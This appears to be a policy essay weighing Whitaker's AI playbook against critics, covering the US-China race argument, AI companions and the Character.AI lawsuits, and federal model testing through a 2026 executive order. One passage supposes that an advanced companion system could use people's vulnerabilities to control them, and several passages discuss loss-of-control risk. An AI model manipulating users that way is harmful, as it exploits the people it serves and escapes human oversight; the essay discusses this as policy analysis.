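Transformer names Aschenbrenner among those who spread the race story, and its evidence weakens his claims more than Whitaker's. Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to recognise the importance of artificial general intelligence and compete to develop it. The playbook makes the more modest claims that China can build good language models and is investing heavily in military AI, both of which are compatible with a Chinese strategy centred on industry. Whitaker would also impose tests, export rules and security standards on companies, so he does not use China only as a reason to leave them alone.

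The article gives some support to Mowshowitz's fear about officials. Biden's advisers had used the race argument to justify containing China, and the Trump administration then used it to justify revoking Biden's AI order. So the argument can easily serve opposite policies, although these officials were not carrying out Whitaker's plan. Transformer also reports some harm to cooperation. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening of America's new AI plan, which announced a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Even so, by the spring of 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI.

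### Whitaker's criticism of the safety writers

Whitaker discussed AI safety writers on the City Journal podcast, without naming Mowshowitz. He credited effective altruists and the related rationalist community with seeing the importance of AI early, around 2010, but said they had "fixated" on one hazard, the unintended things an AI system might do. He called the hazard real and compared it to an automated weapon, such as a heat-seeking missile, going wrong. But he said fear of losing control had produced "a myopia", and that these writers had neglected employment and the balance of power between countries.

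He also criticized the effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible and who enjoyed mocking the safety writers. In his experience, many of them doubted that AI would ever do most intellectual work or pilot ships and aircraft, and expected it to be about as important as the internet. He thought they might be right, but that they had no good reasons for their confidence. He also thought both groups paid too little attention to foreign policy, and he wanted the playbook to "carve out a third way".

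Mowshowitz suspected that writers were leaving out the largest dangers because people in Washington had come to reject any mention of them. These remarks suggest that Whitaker may instead have thought loss of control was one serious problem among several. The missile comparison supports this reading, because a stray missile does its damage once, while Mowshowitz feared a loss of control that people could never reverse.

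The charge of myopia is only partly fair. Mowshowitz said little about what China might do with a lead, but others in the same circles had thought about the balance of power for years. One reader of *Against Aschenbrenner* pointed out that in 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism, contrasted a "caution" frame with a "competition" frame and worried that people would overrate competition. Some had gone into government to work on the problem. Transformer links the 2022 chip export controls, which Whitaker wanted to build on, to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, a former researcher on existential risk at Oxford. On employment, the playbook itself recommends only a yearly report.

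Whitaker told City Journal that he wanted his third way to fit AI as it was in 2024 and would be in the near future. That helps explain why the recommendations seemed to Mowshowitz to be meant for a world without general intelligence. But Whitaker thought capable AI agents were very possible within five years, and the administration he was advising would be in office for most of that time.

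## Was its regulation too light or too heavy?

Whitaker would test a few very large models and leave most other AI to customers, courts and existing regulators. But some AI products can harm people whatever the size of the model. Kraus brought up one example, AI companions, on the Center for AI Policy's podcast. These are chatbots that people use as friends, therapists or romantic partners, and the playbook makes no proposal about them.

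### AI companions

Kraus thought AI therapists could bring help to more people at a lower price. He was more uneasy about AI boyfriends and girlfriends that sound human and are available all day. He said people have long kept pets for company, but pets don't talk and no outsider controls them.

Whitaker told Kraus that, for the time being, "I don't think anything should be done" about AI companions. He compared them to the early internet, saying that if someone in 1990 had predicted forums where people obsessed with pinball could discuss it all day, some listeners would have found the idea dystopian and others amazing. He wanted the market to show which uses people found worthwhile, and he expected friends and families to work out their own norms, as they have with phones at the dinner table, though he also thought states could reasonably adopt different rules.

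He did not rule out future government action. If it looked as though everyone would be addicted to AI companions in five years and nobody would talk to each other, he would support steps to prevent it. Until then, he wanted civil society and officials to watch how people used these products.

The Center for AI Policy's writer had accepted trial and error in government hiring but was "far warier" of it for products that affect the human psyche. Efforts to stop deepfakes, fraud and child sexual abuse images made with AI were already falling behind, and the writer thought such harms were very hard to undo once a technology had matured. The writer also connected companions to loss of control, because a system that knows people's deepest vulnerabilities could use them to control people if it ever became advanced enough to try. Even so, the writer called Whitaker's position balanced and proposed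 no rules for companions.

In October 2024, a month before the podcast came out, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a popular companion service, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Other families brought similar suits. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its bots.

The lawsuits do not prove that chatbots caused the deaths, but they expose a weakness in Whitaker's approach. He was waiting for signs of mass isolation, but a product could contribute to the deaths of several children without causing it. Norms are also poor protection for a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot in private, because the teenager's family does not know about it.

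Some of what followed fits his expectations. Families sued, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025, the kind of variation between states he had in mind. But these corrections came after the deaths, and the company itself did not restrict minors until a year after Garcia sued.

The playbook's tests would probably not have helped, since a companion chatbot can run on a model far below the threshold and Whitaker chose the tests mainly to find military and weapons abilities. His incident-reporting rule might have done more, because it would cover an AI system that does "major harm". A company that learned of a child's death after long conversations with its chatbot might have had to tell the government. Whitaker does not seem to have had such cases in mind, since his examples were mostly trivial.

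### The reception on the right

McGillis's interview for City Journal, the institute's own magazine, was friendly. He asked Whitaker to explain AI as if to a five-year-old, then asked about energy, programming jobs and which chatbots to try. He asked about the downsides of a restriction only once, when discussing the proposal to keep models from adversaries, which Whitaker promptly softened. McGillis never brought up federal testing.

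Whitaker himself didn't mention during the interview that he wanted a government institute to evaluate every model above a certain size. When McGillis asked him to imagine an audience with the president and the cabinet, he picked energy production and cybersecurity as the ideas that excited him most. The interview is therefore little evidence of whether conservatives would accept the institute.

McGillis was "very concerned" that deepfakes could destabilise politics, a fear that often leads to more regulation. Whitaker was calmer, and wanted only campaigns and the political groups that support them to disclose any use of deepfakes. He saw no good way to stop hostile foreigners, who could remove any watermark, and he expected people to trust video and audio less.

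Radio Free Hillsdale (2024) broadcasts programmes made by students. Its notes for Estruth's interview present the report as a set of answers on America's lead, national security and AI safety. They mention no criticism, which is usual for promotional notes.

Tyler Cowen's link to the playbook, which surprised Mowshowitz, is harder to interpret. Cowen opposed SB 1047, the California bill, even though it required no official approval before a release. In *Saturday assorted links*, a post from around mid-2024, he recommended an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball on what would go wrong with the bill. Ball used public choice theory, which treats officials as people with their own interests. One of its standard warnings is that a new agency will look for ways to expand its powers. Cowen added that he did not see why people such as Dan Hendrycks, a leading supporter of the bill, did not understand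 this.

In March 2026 Cowen argued that the United States would lose the technological race if it nationalised AI development or slowed it down, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026). Whitaker's report proposes neither, and it includes much that an opponent of regulation could welcome, such as more visas for researchers and fewer environmental reviews for chip factories. Cowen could have linked to the report for those ideas and still disliked its proposals for testing.

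### What became of federal testing

Many free-market writers agree with Whitaker that America must keep its lead, but conclude that the government should mostly stay out of the way. James Pethokoukis made the first point in Faster, Please!'s *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, an interview about AI regulation in general with Thierer, of the free-market think tank R Street Institute. In his introduction, Pethokoukis said that many politicians had come to see losing America's competitive edge as a much more real threat than the "supposed" existential risk from AI.

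The second Trump administration began from a similar position. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, which removed the basis for the federal threshold of 10^26 operations about six months after Whitaker had recommended keeping it. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that three days later Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, and that in July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" so that American companies could innovate faster than their competitors.

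Federal testing continued, however, with the renamed AI Safety Institute evaluating models by agreement with their developers. On *Unpacking America's AI Action Plan*, a podcast from the New York law firm Paul, Weiss, one speaker noted that the plan still called for robust standards on national security, export controls and government purchasing. The speaker saw this as real continuity with Biden's policy, while a colleague, Katherine Forrest, put more weight on the philosophical divide between that policy and the plan. Whitaker had justified testing almost entirely on national security grounds, so his proposal was better placed to survive the change of government than one that also rested on civil rights.

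In the spring of 2026 the administration became more cautious. Anthropic had revealed that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in software, which could help an attacker break into sensitive systems. According to Klare, the company and the government first tried to restrict access to the model, but experts soon realised that other developers, including some in China, had similar models or would have them before long. In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering having several agencies, including the National Security Agency, review new models before their public release.

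### The case against government review

Libertarians and conservatives immediately criticized the White House's proposal. They did not discuss Whitaker's report, but some of their objections also apply to it.

Turner Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made the most developed case in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). The playbook in the title is China's. He argued that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions. Officials might begin by asking for proof that a model will not help build cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask the company to explain why its model's answers conflict with federal policy.

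He used China to show how this could happen. In 2022 its government began making internet platforms register their algorithms, and in 2023 it required security assessments for public AI services. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model fitted "core socialist values", and the register turned into a licensing system.

China is weak evidence about the United States, because its government controlled political speech long before it registered any algorithms. A more relevant case, which Loesel does not mention, is the dispute in February 2026 when Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which according to Klare essentially barred it from federal contracts, and the matter went to court. This supports Loesel's view that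 officials will use whatever leverage they have. But Hegseth did this without any licensing power, so keeping tests voluntary would not fully protect companies from such pressure.

Whitaker answers the charge of overregulation by saying that only the largest models would face tests, and that the threshold would rise if models of a certain size proved harmless. In July 2024 the rule would have covered very little. Meta trained its largest Llama model with about 4 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. But if the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, they would exceed six times the threshold within two years. Unless officials kept raising the threshold, it would gradually cover ordinary commercial models.

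This reply addresses concerns about small companies better than it addresses Loesel's worry about government power over the leading laboratories, which would face the tests. The playbook also limits that power, though, because a bad result would mainly restrict a model's export. Officials would therefore have less leverage over a company that sells access to American customers than over one that publishes its weights.

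Whitaker shares some of Loesel's concern about speech. He opposes regulating chatbots for saying "bad" words, and he wants the market to offer models with different political leanings. But he would have the AI Safety Institute develop the detailed criteria for testing, and his list of dangers includes superhuman persuasion. An administration that disliked a model's politics might try to stretch the test for persuasion to cover its political views, and he proposes no safeguard against this.

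Juan Londono, a technology analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, criticized officials for promising a light touch and then panicking when more capable models appeared (*If the administration panics at every AI advance*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Some wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug". He argued that models will keep improving, so a government that reacts this way each time will make its rules ever harsher. He also pointed out that no regulator 30 years ago foresaw online commerce or the many small businesses that depend on it.

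Whitaker used the same comparison with the internet to defend leaving AI companions unregulated, but he would not extend it to the strongest models. To avoid the improvisation that Londono criticises, he proposed that the government acquire its powers early and use them only when tests found a dangerous ability. A model that helps amateurs attack computer systems plausibly justifies using them. By that standard, the administration erred by repealing the rules before it needed them.

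Loesel and Londono both supported voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the institute that Whitaker wanted to expand. Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving it early access to their models since 2024, and many other leading laboratories agreed to do so in the week that Loesel wrote. So they disagree with Whitaker mainly about whether testing should be compulsory, since he describes his evaluations as "mandatory". Voluntary tests avoid some of the dangers of licensing, but a developer can withdraw when a bad result would hurt it most.

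Loesel favoured a suggestion by Ball and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar and adjunct fellow at Cato, that laboratories share models with important new abilities a few weeks before release. Days later, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) asked for a larger government role in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*. They argued that better testing would help America stay ahead, because the army and private companies will hesitate to adopt systems they cannot rely on. They wanted the government to survey the leading laboratories every three months about their most capable models, including those used only internally. The legal basis would be the Defense Production Act, which Biden had also used to make developers report their test results.

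Frazier and Rozenshtein would also use that law to protect laboratories from antitrust suits if they agree not to release models with certain abilities. Unlike the playbook's tests, this protection would reduce the competitive pressure on a company that wants to wait.

They also found that the government had become less able to do some of this work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Whitaker wanted to help write the standards for reporting AI incidents, had lost about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people, and planned to fill just over 300 posts.

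### The order of June 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system. The NSA and the Treasury would create classified benchmarks to decide when a model's abilities made it a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then give the government access to the model for 30 days before sharing it with anyone else. A presidential memorandum four days later required rigorous testing of the AI systems that the national security agencies use.

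The order and the playbook would often pick out different models. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers, the playbook would not require a test, because the model would be below its threshold. The order could cover the model, but the developer would be free to withhold it from the government. A model trained with six times as many operations but not good at hacking would need an evaluation under the playbook and might never involve the NSA.

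Stephen Pimentel, an engineer and essayist, criticised the order in Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026). He accepted that the cyber threats were real and that the agencies were competent. But he objected that the threshold, benchmarks and evaluation criteria were all secret, so the public could not tell how officials were using their power. He also doubted that the rural hospitals and community banks named as beneficiaries had the staff to use classified threat information. In his view, the order moved authority from NIST, which works openly and collaboratively, to the security agencies. Mowshowitz had worried about how officials at such agencies would handle a plan like Whitaker's.

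The playbook avoids part of this problem because Whitaker would keep the work at NIST and his threshold is a published number. But he wants the government to take part in the most sensitive evaluations, and officials could hardly publish the details of a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Any version of the plan would therefore involve some of the secrecy that Pimentel dislikes.
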